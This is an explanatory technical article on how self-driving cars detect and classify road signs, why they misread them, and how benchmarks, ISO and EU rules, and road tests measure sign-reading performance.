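# Why self-driving cars misread road signs, and how sign reading is tested and made robust

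## How a car reads a road sign

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying them. It reached ordinary cars in 2008, when Opel sold the Insignia with a camera system that detected speed limits and overtaking bans and showed them to the driver. Self-driving cars use the same technique but send the result to the software that controls speed and steering, with no driver to ignore a wrong reading. The models learn from example images and fail most on signs that are rare, worn, partly hidden, temporary or missing from those images.

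### A code of shape, colour, symbol and text

Road signs are fairly easy for a camera to read because people designed them as a code. Most of Europe follows the Vienna *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), which separates signs that warn of danger from signs that regulate and signs that inform. Under the treaty, each class has characteristic shapes and colours, and signs use symbols instead of words wherever possible. A round sign with a red border prohibits or restricts something, and the number 60 inside it makes it a speed limit. A small panel below a sign can limit it to certain hours or vehicles, or change its meaning. For example, a give-way triangle over a panel with the word STOP and a distance announces a stop sign further on.

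Signs still differ between countries. The treaty offers two models of warning sign, a triangle and a diamond, and two models of stop sign, and each country picks one of each. Countries may also add their own signs where the treaty prescribes none. Electronic signs may swap light and dark, showing a white number on black instead of a black number on white, but any red must stay red.

The United States has its own code, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration publishes. The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for the stop sign and the circle for the advance warning of a railway crossing, and it puts most warnings on a diamond. An American speed limit sign is a white rectangle with the words SPEED LIMIT above the number. A model trained only on German roads, where speed limit signs are round, would have little basis for recognising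 the American sign. Germany also marks a road that has right of way with a yellow-centred diamond, which looks rather like an American warning sign, so the model could confuse the two.

The American code is also open-ended. State and local agencies may write new word signs without first running the experiment that a new symbol requires, so nobody can compile a complete list of American signs. FHWA acknowledges that some of these messages might be unclear to road users. Ordinary signs are still designed for people, but the manual makes some provision for machines. It has a part on automated vehicles, and its chapter on signs permits scannable codes that driving software can read, provided that drivers cannot readily see them.

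### One speed-limit sign, stage by stage

A round 60 sign might stand on the right of a German trunk road, just where an exit lane splits off. A car on the main road has to decide how fast to drive, starting from a few reddish pixels.

First, a detector searches each camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. Detection relies almost entirely on cameras. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that signs are small, finely detailed and dependent on colour, so laser scanners and radar usually add only supporting evidence. A detector can miss a sign or raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking a speed-limit sticker on the back of a van for a road sign (Magnussen, Le and colleagues, *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*).

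Engineers score a detector with two numbers, one for each kind of error:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{signs found}}{\text{signs present}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{boxes that hold a sign}}{\text{all boxes drawn}}$$

Suppose a car passes 100 signs and the detector draws 110 boxes, 95 of them on signs. Recall, the share of signs found, is 95%, and precision, the share of boxes that are on signs, is 95/110, or about 86%. Engineers can raise recall by letting the detector report weaker candidates, but precision usually falls, so the two numbers have to be judged together. Both also depend on how closely a box must match a sign to count as finding it. In the German detection contest described in *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, 2013), a box counted if the area it shared with the hand-drawn box was at least 60% of the total area the two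 covered.

Next, the classifier scales the contents of the box to a fixed size and assigns them to a category. It typically errs by confusing signs within a family, such as the 60 and 80 speed limits, because distance and blur obscure the digits more than the round shape and red border. In most of the programs that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) compared in *Man vs. Computer*, a misread speed limit was usually classified as another speed limit, and a misread danger sign as another danger sign. Some newer systems detect and classify signs in one network, but detection errors and classification errors remain distinct and need different fixes.

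A car's camera captures many images of the same sign as the car approaches. Stallkamp and colleagues, recording at 25 frames a second, collected between about 5 and 250 images of a sign in one drive past it. Each such drive counts as one encounter, however many frames it fills. Tracking software links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign and pools the readings, so that one bad frame does not determine the result. The software can mistakenly join two neighbouring signs into one. It can also give repeated readings too much weight, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and twenty wrong readings in a row may have a single cause.

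By now the car has reliably read the sign as "60", but it must still determine whether the limit applies to it. Under the Vienna Convention, a sign applies across the whole carriageway unless its position, an arrow or the road markings tie it to particular lanes. The sign in the example applies only to the exit lane, and the typical error is to obey it anyway and brake on the main road. Human drivers can make the same mistake. Where two roads meet at a sharp angle, FHWA advises road agencies to turn or shield a stop sign so that drivers on the other road cannot read it.

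If the car does take the exit, its software must turn the sign's category into a rule. "Speed limit 60" becomes something like "at most 60 km/h from here until a contrary sign or the next intersection", the default in the Vienna Convention. The same sign at the entrance to a built-up area applies throughout that area. At this stage, the software can get the limit's extent or unit wrong, for instance by dropping the limit too early or mistaking kilometres for miles. Some limits have no sign. FHWA notes that American states set maximum speeds by law for whole classes of road.

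In the last step, software called the planner decides what the car does. Even when it has the right rule, it may brake too late, or so hard that the car behind cannot stop.

Failures in these stages fall into four types: the car failed to detect the sign, mistook it for a different one, misinterpreted what it required, or interpreted it correctly but acted wrongly. A better classifier fixes only the second type, although all four can look the same from outside, as when a car does 80 past a 60 sign.

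### Why a classifier must always name something

A classifier begins with random internal weights. During training, software feeds it images that people have labelled, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the weights so that the correct category scores slightly higher next time. Over many passes through the images, the network develops filters that respond to edges, colours and digit shapes. These filters form because they lower the error on the training images, not because anyone programs them in.

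The last layer of the network produces one raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training increases $p_k$ for the correct label, usually by minimising $-\log p_k$. The denominator sums over every category on the list, so the $p_k$ always add up to 1. The list is a closed set, so the classifier must choose from it even when nothing on it fits.

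A classifier with three categories, "limit 50", "limit 80" and "stop", might be given a type of sign that was not in its training data, such as a round, red-bordered weight limit of 5.5 tonnes. The border and the leading 5 resemble those of a 50 sign, so the raw scores for the three categories might be 4.0, 1.5 and −1.0.

| Category | Raw score $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 50 | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.918 |
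| Limit 80 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.075 |
| Stop | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.006 |

The classifier gives "limit 50" a confidence of 92%. If every score were 10 lower, as if the image barely resembled anything on the list, the confidence would still be 92%, because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its output measures how much better "limit 50" fits than the other two categories, not how well it fits on its own.

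This is also why a simple confidence threshold gives limited protection. For signs on the list, engineers can check whether answers at 92% confidence are right about 92% of the time. But the classifier is always wrong about a sign that isn't on the list, whatever its confidence. Methods for rejecting unknown signs are designed to address this problem.

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, either in appearance or in category. A 60 sign under snow differs from the training images in appearance, but the correct answer is still on the classifier's list, so a better classifier could find it. A weight limit sign shown to the three-category classifier differs in category. The correct answer is not on the list, so no classifier limited to that list can give it.

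### The German benchmark and its human rivals

Before 2011, nobody could say which sign classifier was best because research groups tested on private collections of images, which were often small. Some groups also had not made clear whether pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both training and test data. To fix this, a group at the Ruhr University Bochum created the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset and contest. More than 20 teams entered the online round, and the final took place at a neural networks conference in 2011.

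Stallkamp and colleagues took the images from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. The finished set has 51,840 images in 43 categories. They put all images of the same physical sign in either the training data or the test data, never both, which fixes the flaw in the earlier work.

They also tested people. In one experiment, 32 volunteers divided the test images, about 400 each, and clicked the category they saw. Each image appeared in its original form, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast. In another experiment, eight candidates sorted the same 500 images, and the best of them then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions.

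A team from the Swiss institute IDSIA won with a committee of convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Each network shrank the sign to 48 by 48 pixels and ended in 43 outputs, one per category. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, overall and for four groups of signs.

| | All | Speed limits | Danger | Mandatory | Unique designs |
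|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of networks | 99.46 | 99.47 | 99.07 | 99.89 | 99.22 |
| Best person | 99.22 | 98.32 | 99.21 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Average person | 98.84 | 97.63 | 98.67 | 99.72 | 100.00 |
| Simple linear classifier | 95.68 | 95.37 | 93.73 | 97.18 | 98.63 |

The machine won by 99.46% to 99.22%, a gap of about 30 images out of 12,630. The benchmark keeps 30 images from each drive past a sign, so the gap is equivalent to a single drive past one sign. Stallkamp and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats each image as a separate trial. Images of the same sign tend to be read correctly or misread together, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

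More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in tiny images where the digits were illegible. That person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels, while the programs got somewhat worse on the largest images, perhaps because nearby signs blur as the car passes. So the networks beat people on small, poor images, but not on signs that a person can see properly.

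A later network raised the record to 99.71%, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*.

### Why near-perfect scores did not settle the problem

In 2013, Houben and colleagues wrote that one might regard sign classification as solved if detection were optimal. This was reasonable by the benchmark's criteria, but the criteria themselves were flawed.

The contest organisers began with 2,416 physical signs in 70 categories and discarded every category with fewer than nine usable signs, which left 43. This was sensible for a contest, since nobody can train or score a category on three examples, but it removed 27 categories of rare signs, the kind a car is most likely to misread. The organisers also dropped any sign with fewer than 30 images, which is 1.2 seconds of view at 25 frames a second. The test therefore excluded signs that come into view at the last moment, such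 as from behind a lorry.

The remaining test set holds 12,630 images but only 421 physical signs, because each sign appears in 30 images. Each category has about ten test signs on average. A category at the minimum size for inclusion had nine signs in total, and a quarter of those, about two, went into the test set. A system could therefore score 99.46% over all the images and still fail on half the test signs in such a category.

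People had also located the signs in advance, which is the detector's job in a car. The images were cropped to centre the sign, and two of the winning committee's few errors came from crops that were off-centre. In Houben and colleagues' contest, the leading detectors did nearly as well on whole images, with perfect scores for some groups of signs. But that test had 360 signs from drives around one city, and the team with the best overall results needed several seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car.

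Test data can also be too similar to training data. Randomly splitting images from the same drives gives both sets the same camera, season and sign manufacturer. Magnussen and colleagues warn that such tests inflate accuracy, and cite a system whose error rate nearly tripled, from 1.8% on German signs to 5% on Italian ones, although the two countries share a sign code.

Finally, the benchmark only tests whether a sign is assigned to the right category. It counts every mistake equally, so reading 60 as 80 is scored the same as confusing two warnings, and it includes no lanes, panels or planner. Fourteen years after the GTSRB paper, Zhao and colleagues still list tiny signs, rare categories, inconsistent national categories, compound signs with a lot of text and bad weather as open challenges. They add that the field has no common test of whether a recognised sign leads to the right driving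 rule.

### Why failures remain

Researchers offer different explanations for what still goes wrong, and the explanations matter because each recommends a different way to spend money.

The simplest explanation is that the models have had too little varied data. For example, a third of the signs in the GTSRB contest's dataset were speed limits, and the linear classifier tended to call any round sign a speed limit. IDSIA's team randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the training images so that its networks trained on more variation than the camera had recorded. If too little varied data is the whole problem, collecting more should fix it, and million-image datasets such as TS-1M are built on that assumption.

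Another explanation is that a network learns to rely on superficial cues in the data it already has. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not that feature defines the sign. Among the GTSRB categories, the right-of-way sign is both diamond-shaped and yellow. A network that learns only "yellow in the middle" can do very well in training, even though the shape is the more reliable cue. The winning committee seems to have made this kind of error. One right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of its total error. The committee failed on about half the images of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly washed out. The diamond was still visible, and Stallkamp and colleagues remark that people generally have no trouble with this sign because of its unique shape.

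That result covers only one sign, and nobody examined the networks to see which feature they used, so it is only suggestive. Surface resemblance misleads people too. At low resolution, human volunteers confused the winding-road warning with the deer-crossing warning, since both have dark pixels along a diagonal. Still, if superficial cues are to blame, more images of the usual kind will help little, because yellow and diamond shapes will still appear together. Training needs images that separate the two, such as overexposed or faded diamonds.

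In both explanations, a sign is a picture to match. The third explanation is that the models have no knowledge of what signs are for. In a closed-set classifier, "speed limit 60" is an output number with no connection to speed, roads or law. A person who sees an unfamiliar word sign can usually work out what the highway agency meant. Zhao and colleagues describe signs as symbols that carry rules, and report a recent turn towards vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and might supply some of the missing knowledge. The GTSRB comparison could not have shown people's advantage here because it left out the road, the traffic and the successive views that people use when they drive.

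Knowing what a sign is for does not make a blurred digit easier to read, and blurred digits are where the networks beat the best person. For misread numbers and washed-out colours, the first two explanations are more plausible, and an experimenter can separate them by adding ordinary training images and then images that break the usual pairing of cues. The van with the sticker is a different problem, because a crop of the sticker may be identical to a crop of a real sign on a post. A classifier that receives only the crop must then give both the same answer. Training it on more crops cannot help, because the information that distinguishes the two lies outside the crop.

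## Deciding what must be read, from how far and how reliably

Before training a sign-reading system, a team has to write down which signs the system must read, from what distance, and how often it may fail. Without these requirements, the team will probably optimise whatever the benchmark measures, and a score of 99% on cropped images doesn't show whether the car can stop in time.

### Listing the signs and the harm

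The list of signs a driving system must read starts from its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A shuttle on one campus may encounter a few dozen types of sign, while a car sold across Europe encounters every national variant. For speed limits, an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) already lists the signs of each member state. The regulation sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, which shows drivers the speed limit and either warns them or slows the car when they exceed it.

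For each sign, the list needs to include what the car must do and the harm that follows from missing the sign or reacting to one that isn't there.

| Sign | What the car must do | If it misses a real sign | If it sees one that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt at the line | It drives into crossing traffic | It stops without warning and the car behind may hit it |
| Lower limit at roadworks | Slow down before the sign | It passes workers too fast | It slows for no reason in fast traffic |
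| No entry | Take another road | It meets oncoming traffic | It makes a detour or gets stuck |
| End of a speed limit | Speed up if safe | It holds up traffic | It speeds up where the limit still applies |

For the first three signs, missing a real one is usually worse than detecting one that isn't there. The reverse is true for the end of a speed limit, so the car should need stronger evidence before acting on that sign, and a single confidence threshold cannot suit both cases.

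These entries usually go in a risk register. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Carlton and Eshete (2023) apply the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, to cars that drive themselves for at least part of a journey. They recommend recording each risk's likelihood, impact, score, affected systems, response and the people responsible, and updating the register as long as the product is in use. NIST hosts the document, but it is a thesis marked version 0.0, not a NIST standard.

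### How far away the car must read a sign

The width of a sign in the image depends on its real width $W$, its distance $Z$ and the camera's focal length $f$, measured in pixels:

$$w=\frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide and 50 m away spans 2,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 30 pixels in the image. If the digits take up a third of the sign's height, they are about 10 pixels tall. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the car covers the 50 m to the sign in 1.8 seconds.

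Whether 1.8 seconds is enough depends on what the sign requires. To slow from speed $v$ to speed $u$ at a steady deceleration $a$, after a delay $t$, a car needs the distance

$$d=v\,t+\frac{v^2-u^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a half-second delay, which has to cover reading the sign over several frames, the planner's decision and the brakes' response. It uses two braking rates. The gentler one, 3 m/s², is the most the EU rules allow for a speed-assistance system that slows the car automatically. The firmer one, 5 m/s², is the upper limit for cruise-control braking in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the test procedure of an independent body that rates new cars for safety.

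| Change of speed (km/h) | Distance at 3 m/s² | Sign width there | Distance at 5 m/s² | Sign width there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 142 m | 11 pixels | 91 m | 16 pixels |
| 100 to 60 | 96 m | 16 pixels | 63 m | 24 pixels |
| 100 to 80 | 60 m | 25 pixels | 42 m | 36 pixels |
| 50 to 0 | 39 m | 38 pixels | 26 m | 57 pixels |

A car that first reads the sign at 50 m can therefore stop comfortably from 50 km/h, or slow from 100 to 80 km/h with firm braking. To stop from 100 km/h, it would have to brake at 10.7 m/s² over the 36 m left after the half-second delay, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

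Road agencies often put a warning some distance before a stop sign because drivers also need notice. If the car relies on that warning, the requirement has to cover it, because missing it is then as serious as missing the stop sign.

Testing has to establish how many pixels a classifier needs. In the German benchmark, the best person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels. That figure is a cautious guide, not a minimum, because the networks handled small images better. This sign reaches 45 pixels only at 33 m.

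A longer lens that doubles the focal length to 4,000 pixels also doubles the sign's width in the image at every distance, but if the image is 1,920 pixels wide, it narrows the field of view from 51° to 27°. A sign 5 m to the side of the camera's line of sight then leaves the picture at 21 m instead of 10 m, so the car loses the closest views, where the sign would be largest and clearest.

Signs are harder to read in time at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and the car has less time to read. In *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues found that a car that met the EU requirements recognised signs later as its speed increased.

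A parked lorry or a bend can also hide a sign until the last moment. The EU requirement applies to signs in clear view for at least one second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m. At that distance the sign is 54 pixels wide and easy to read, but the car is far too close to stop for it. A better classifier can't fix this, so the car has to approach more slowly or already know about the sign, for example from a map.

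### Triggering conditions

A sign reader can cause a crash even when nothing in it is broken, for example by reading a faded 60 as 80. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. A misreading like this one falls under ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", which covers systems that work as built but not well enough.

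ISO (2022) defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as when nobody wrote a rule for a limit that applies only to the exit lane, or in the performance, as when the classifier cannot tell 60 from 80 at low contrast. Either can go unnoticed until a particular circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

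For example, low sun on a faded 60 sign at roadworks might be the triggering condition that causes a classifier with a weakness at low contrast to output 80. ISO calls a wrong result from one component an output insufficiency. The planner then drives at 80 km/h, which is hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, such as a worker stepping into the lane, and on whether somebody regains control in time.

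Engineers can intervene at several points in this chain. For example, they can train the classifier on low-contrast signs or prevent the planner from raising the car's speed based on a single poor reading.

Driving more kilometres on ordinary roads mostly repeats easy cases, so ISO's examples of suitable measures include deliberately introducing potential triggering conditions, as well as long-term road tests and monitoring of cars in use. The standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. A team can stage a known scenario, such as a faded sign in low sun, but it has to search for the unknown ones.

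### Turning a manual's warnings into tests

Owner's manuals are an easy source of conditions known to cause errors. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists 29 circumstances in which the system may misread a sign, recognise it late or miss it, including bent, faded, snow-covered and shadowed signs, tunnel entrances, spray from the vehicle ahead and dirt on the windscreen. Honda also lists four reasons the display may show the wrong speed limit, such as a sign at an exit that does not apply to the driver's lane. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* covers both exit signs and signs attached to other vehicles.

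These warnings are too vague to test. "Faded" could mean slightly pale or almost white. A tester has to choose a measurable property, vary it in steps and hold everything else constant. The levels below are examples.

| Honda's warning | What the tester varies | Example levels |
|---|---|---|
| Faded sign | Contrast, compared with a new sign | 100, 75, 50 and 25% |
| Bent or rotated sign | Angle by which the face turns away from the camera | 0, 20, 40 and 60° |
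| Snow, mud or frost | Share of the face covered | 0, 10, 25 and 50% |
| Sign in shadow | Share of the face in shade | 0, 25, 50 and 100% |
| Driving into low sun | Height of the sun above the horizon | 40, 20, 10 and 5° |

A useful test result would be that the system reads a 60 sign correctly down to 50% contrast and fails at 25%. Where a sign is damaged or covered matters as well as how much, since a strip of snow across the digits hides more information than the same strip along the border. Angle and distance both affect how wide a sign appears in the image. A sign turned by 60° looks half as wide, so at 50 m it is as many pixels wide as a sign facing the camera at 100 m.

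Some of Honda's warnings concern the car itself, including heavy loads, modified suspension and trailers, all of which can tilt the camera. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a one-degree tilt shifts the image by about 35 pixels, more than the width of the sign at 50 m. That shift could mislead software that uses a sign's position in the image to judge where the sign is.

The conditions also occur together. Five conditions at four levels each give 1,024 combinations, which is a lot to stage on a test track. Testing every pair of conditions, with the other three at their easiest level, takes at most 160 combinations. These would include the faded sign in low sun.

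The requirement should also specify what the car does when it detects a sign but can't read it. Reporting the sign as unreadable is safer than guessing, provided the planner has a rule for unreadable signs.

Manuals don't show how often these failures happen. They also help protect the manufacturer from legal claims, so a long list of warnings may be due more to legal caution than to a poor system.

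### One system, four scores

An accuracy figure such as 95% means little unless the unit is stated, because engineers may count video frames, physical signs, encounters with signs, or kilometres driven with the correct speed limit.

In an invented example, a car drives ten times along a 100 km route with 20 speed-limit signs. Twelve stand on open roads, where each is in view for 100 frames and sets the limit for 7.5 km. The other eight stand in towns and at roadworks, where each is in view for 20 frames and sets the limit for 1.25 km. The system always reads the open-road signs. It reads each of the other eight on five of the ten drives, and when it fails, it gets every frame wrong and shows the wrong limit until the next sign.

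| Unit | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 12,800 of 13,600 | 94% |
| Kilometres | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Encounters | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Signs read on every drive | 12 of 20 | 60% |

All four figures describe the same drives. Counting by frames or kilometres gives most of the weight to open roads, where signs stay in view longer and limits last longer. Counting by encounters gives every drive past a sign equal weight. The 60% shows that the failures are spread over eight places rather than confined to one or two bad signs, which helps in finding the cause.

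For safety, the best basic unit is usually the encounter with a sign, because the car could respond wrongly each time. Distance is also useful because it measures how far a driver travels with a wrong speed limit. Frames are mainly useful for debugging. They can show a reading that alternates between 60 and 80, a kind of inconsistency over time that Zhao and colleagues think current benchmarks measure poorly.

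### What European rules require, and what road tests found

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold since July 2024. The European Commission requires three tests of how well the system determines the speed limit.

In the first test, an independent tester chooses at least three different numerical speed-limit signs, including an electronic one, and places them where the car's map has no record of them. The car must display the correct limit for every sign no later than two seconds after driving past it. Another test does the same for signs that imply a limit without stating one, such as a motorway sign, but allows the car to use its map.

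The last test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads and motorways (together with similar fast roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

$$TP_D=\frac{\text{distance with the correct limit}}{\text{total distance}}\times 100\%$$

where the total leaves out stretches that the rules exempt. The car passes if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. Testers can stop after 300 km if the score has settled.

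These rules measure errors by distance, so they allow many errors in towns. On a route with 100 km of urban road, the car can have the wrong limit for 20 km of that road. If the limit changed every 500 m, the car could be wrong on 40 stretches of street and still pass.

The rules also exclude most of the conditions Honda warns about. The performance requirements do not cover signs that are significantly faded or bent, or partly hidden by leaves, snow or dirt. They also exclude blinding sun, and fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs hard to see. A car that passes can therefore read signs in good condition when visibility is fair. These exclusions are reasonable for a minimum standard, since manufacturers do not maintain the roads, but they leave the triggering conditions largely untested.

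In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, compared the EU's measure with its own. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its team drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) and checked whether each displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
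|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG exceeds the EU's 90% threshold but gets about one speed-limit change in four wrong. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* notes that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays do not explain these errors.

Comparing the two columns also gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over only 8.7% of the distance, so a typical error covered about a third of the distance that a typical speed limit did. For the BMW, the figure was about a sixth. Either the errors fell mostly on short stretches or the cars soon corrected themselves, but the percentages don't show which.

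Thatcham's engineers also found that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger errors. All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that such readings could make a linked cruise control brake or accelerate hard. A filter that rejects limits outside the national list would remove these errors with little effort, but it would not catch a 60 read as 50, since both are valid limits.

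Three cars on British roads are a small sample, and neither magazine gives the number of limit changes, so the margin of error is unknown. Thatcham also has a commercial interest, since it will use these results in a risk rating it is building for insurers. But the gap between the two measures appears in all three cars, as one would expect if errors cluster on short stretches.

Euro NCAP now scores both measures. Until 2025 it used a route of only 100 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. The new route covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. Euro NCAP counts an event whenever the displayed limit or the real limit changes, so a car loses marks for displaying a limit that doesn't exist. It can also earn credit for correctly ignoring a sign, such as a limit that applies only to lorries.

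The new test also has weaknesses. At least 60% of the route is motorway or similar road and no more than 10% is urban, so a car could be wrong on every city street and still score 90% by distance. The event score should reflect those errors, but it counts only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims the system can handle. The event threshold is also low, at 80% with an allowance of 10%. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance suggested a minimum of 90% of events, which only the BMW would have met.

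### When nobody can overrule the reading

All of these pass marks are for cars with a human driver. Under the EU rules, drivers can switch speed assistance off or override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the manual must tell them they remain responsible for obeying the real limit. The rules also allow the system to switch off automatically while an automated driving system controls the car's speed. A 90% score is therefore a standard for advising a person and should not be applied to a driverless car.

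The deadlines for reading a sign also differ. The EU allows two seconds after the car passes the sign, or 56 m at 100 km/h. A driverless car that must slow from 100 to 60 km/h by the time it reaches the sign has to read it 96 m ahead if it brakes gently, which is about 150 m before the EU deadline.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that draft principles published in June include obeying traffic rules as one of five themes. A team still has to turn such a standard into an acceptable error rate for reading signs.

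One way is to work backwards from accidents. ISO gives the example of deriving an acceptable rate of one accident per so many kilometres from traffic statistics. If $A$ is the acceptable number of accidents per kilometre from missed stop signs, $s$ the average distance between stop signs, and $h$ the share of misses that end in an accident, then the highest acceptable miss rate is

$$p=\frac{A\,s}{h}$$

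Suppose the team accepts one such accident in 10 million km, the car meets a stop sign every 5 km, and one miss in 100 causes an accident. Then $p$ is 0.00005, or one miss in 20,000 encounters. If an attentive driver caught 95% of the misses, $h$ would be 20 times smaller and one miss in 1,000 would be acceptable. These inputs are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own. A 400 km test drive, with perhaps 80 stop signs, is too short to confirm either rate.

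The factor of 20 probably overstates how much the driver helps. It assumes that people catch errors equally well in all conditions, but the low sun that blinds the camera also dazzles the driver. Drivers who trust the system may watch the road less. In ISO's example of a car with a supervising driver, harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect this. A driverless car has neither a supervising driver nor a camera to monitor one, so its designers have to make up for them with other protections.

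The distance and the error rate can now go into one requirement: "On roads with limits up to 100 km/h, in dry daylight, the car identifies a stop sign at least 142 m before the line and misses no more than one encounter in 20,000." With the camera in the example, the sign is only 11 pixels wide at that distance, so the car probably can't meet the requirement however good its classifier is. The team could fit a longer lens, rely on advance warning signs or a map, or limit the car to roads where it drives at 50 km/h and needs only 39 m. These changes cost much less if the team makes them before collecting its data and training its model.

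## Assembling data for rare and foreign signs

A team needs images of each sign its system must read, but for many categories hardly any exist. Speed limit and parking signs stand on almost every street, while signs warning of a ford stand only where a road crosses a stream. Together, these rare categories form the long tail of the data.

The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of street photographs from around the world, has few examples of some sign categories. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021) kept only crops of at least 30 by 30 pixels, which left 59,150 signs in 313 categories, an average of 189 per category. The 25 rarest categories had between about 7 and 54 signs each.

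Driving further does little to fix the shortage of rare signs in a dataset. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, point out that these signs are rare in the data because they are rare on real roads, not because of a mistake in sampling. If one sign in 10,000 belongs to a given category, a team driving at random has to photograph about a million signs to get 100 examples.

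### How overall accuracy hides rare failures

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 signs, a classifier does well on the common categories and badly on two rare ones. Recall is the share of a category's signs that the classifier names correctly.

| Category | Signs in the test | Named correctly | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 50 | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| No parking | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Give way | 80 | 76 | 95% |
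| Height limit | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Ford ahead | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Overall accuracy is 971 out of 1,000, or 97.1%. The average of the five recalls, called macro-recall, is only 70.4%. If category $k$ has $n_k$ test signs and recall $r_k$, and there are $K$ categories, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}\qquad \text{macro-recall}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k$$

If the classifier missed all 20 of the rare signs, accuracy would slip only to 96.4%, while macro-recall would fall to 58.4%.

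The same thing happened with Russian signs. In *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*, Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021) trained a classifier on 106 categories of sign and tested it on 205. It got every sign in the other 99 categories wrong and still scored 88.9%, because those categories made up only 6% of the test images.

Macro-recall also has weaknesses. With five ford signs in the test, one more correct answer raises that category's recall by 20 points and the average by 4, so small changes may be due to chance. Macro-recall also ignores false alarms. A classifier that labelled every doubtful sign "ford ahead" would find all the ford signs, so engineers also report precision, or the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Finally, macro-recall gives every category equal weight, although missing a height limit sign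 in a lorry is much worse than missing a parking sign. Engineers still need the list of harms in the requirement to decide which categories matter most.

### What the public datasets contain

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) compare 22 public datasets with their own, TS-1M, which they built largely by merging existing collections. The table shows some of the main datasets, with image counts rounded to the nearest hundred.

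| Dataset | Country | Categories | Images | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,900 | 167 |
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,800 | 1,206 |
| TT100K | China | 127 | 30,000 | 236 |
| RTSD | Russia | 106 | 105,500 | 995 |
| DFG | Slovenia | 200 | 13,200 | 66 |
| ARTS | United States | 175 | 36,200 | 207 |
| MTSD | Worldwide | 313 | 206,400 | 659 |
| PTSD | Iran | 43 | 16,400 | 382 |
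| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,600 | 2,792 |

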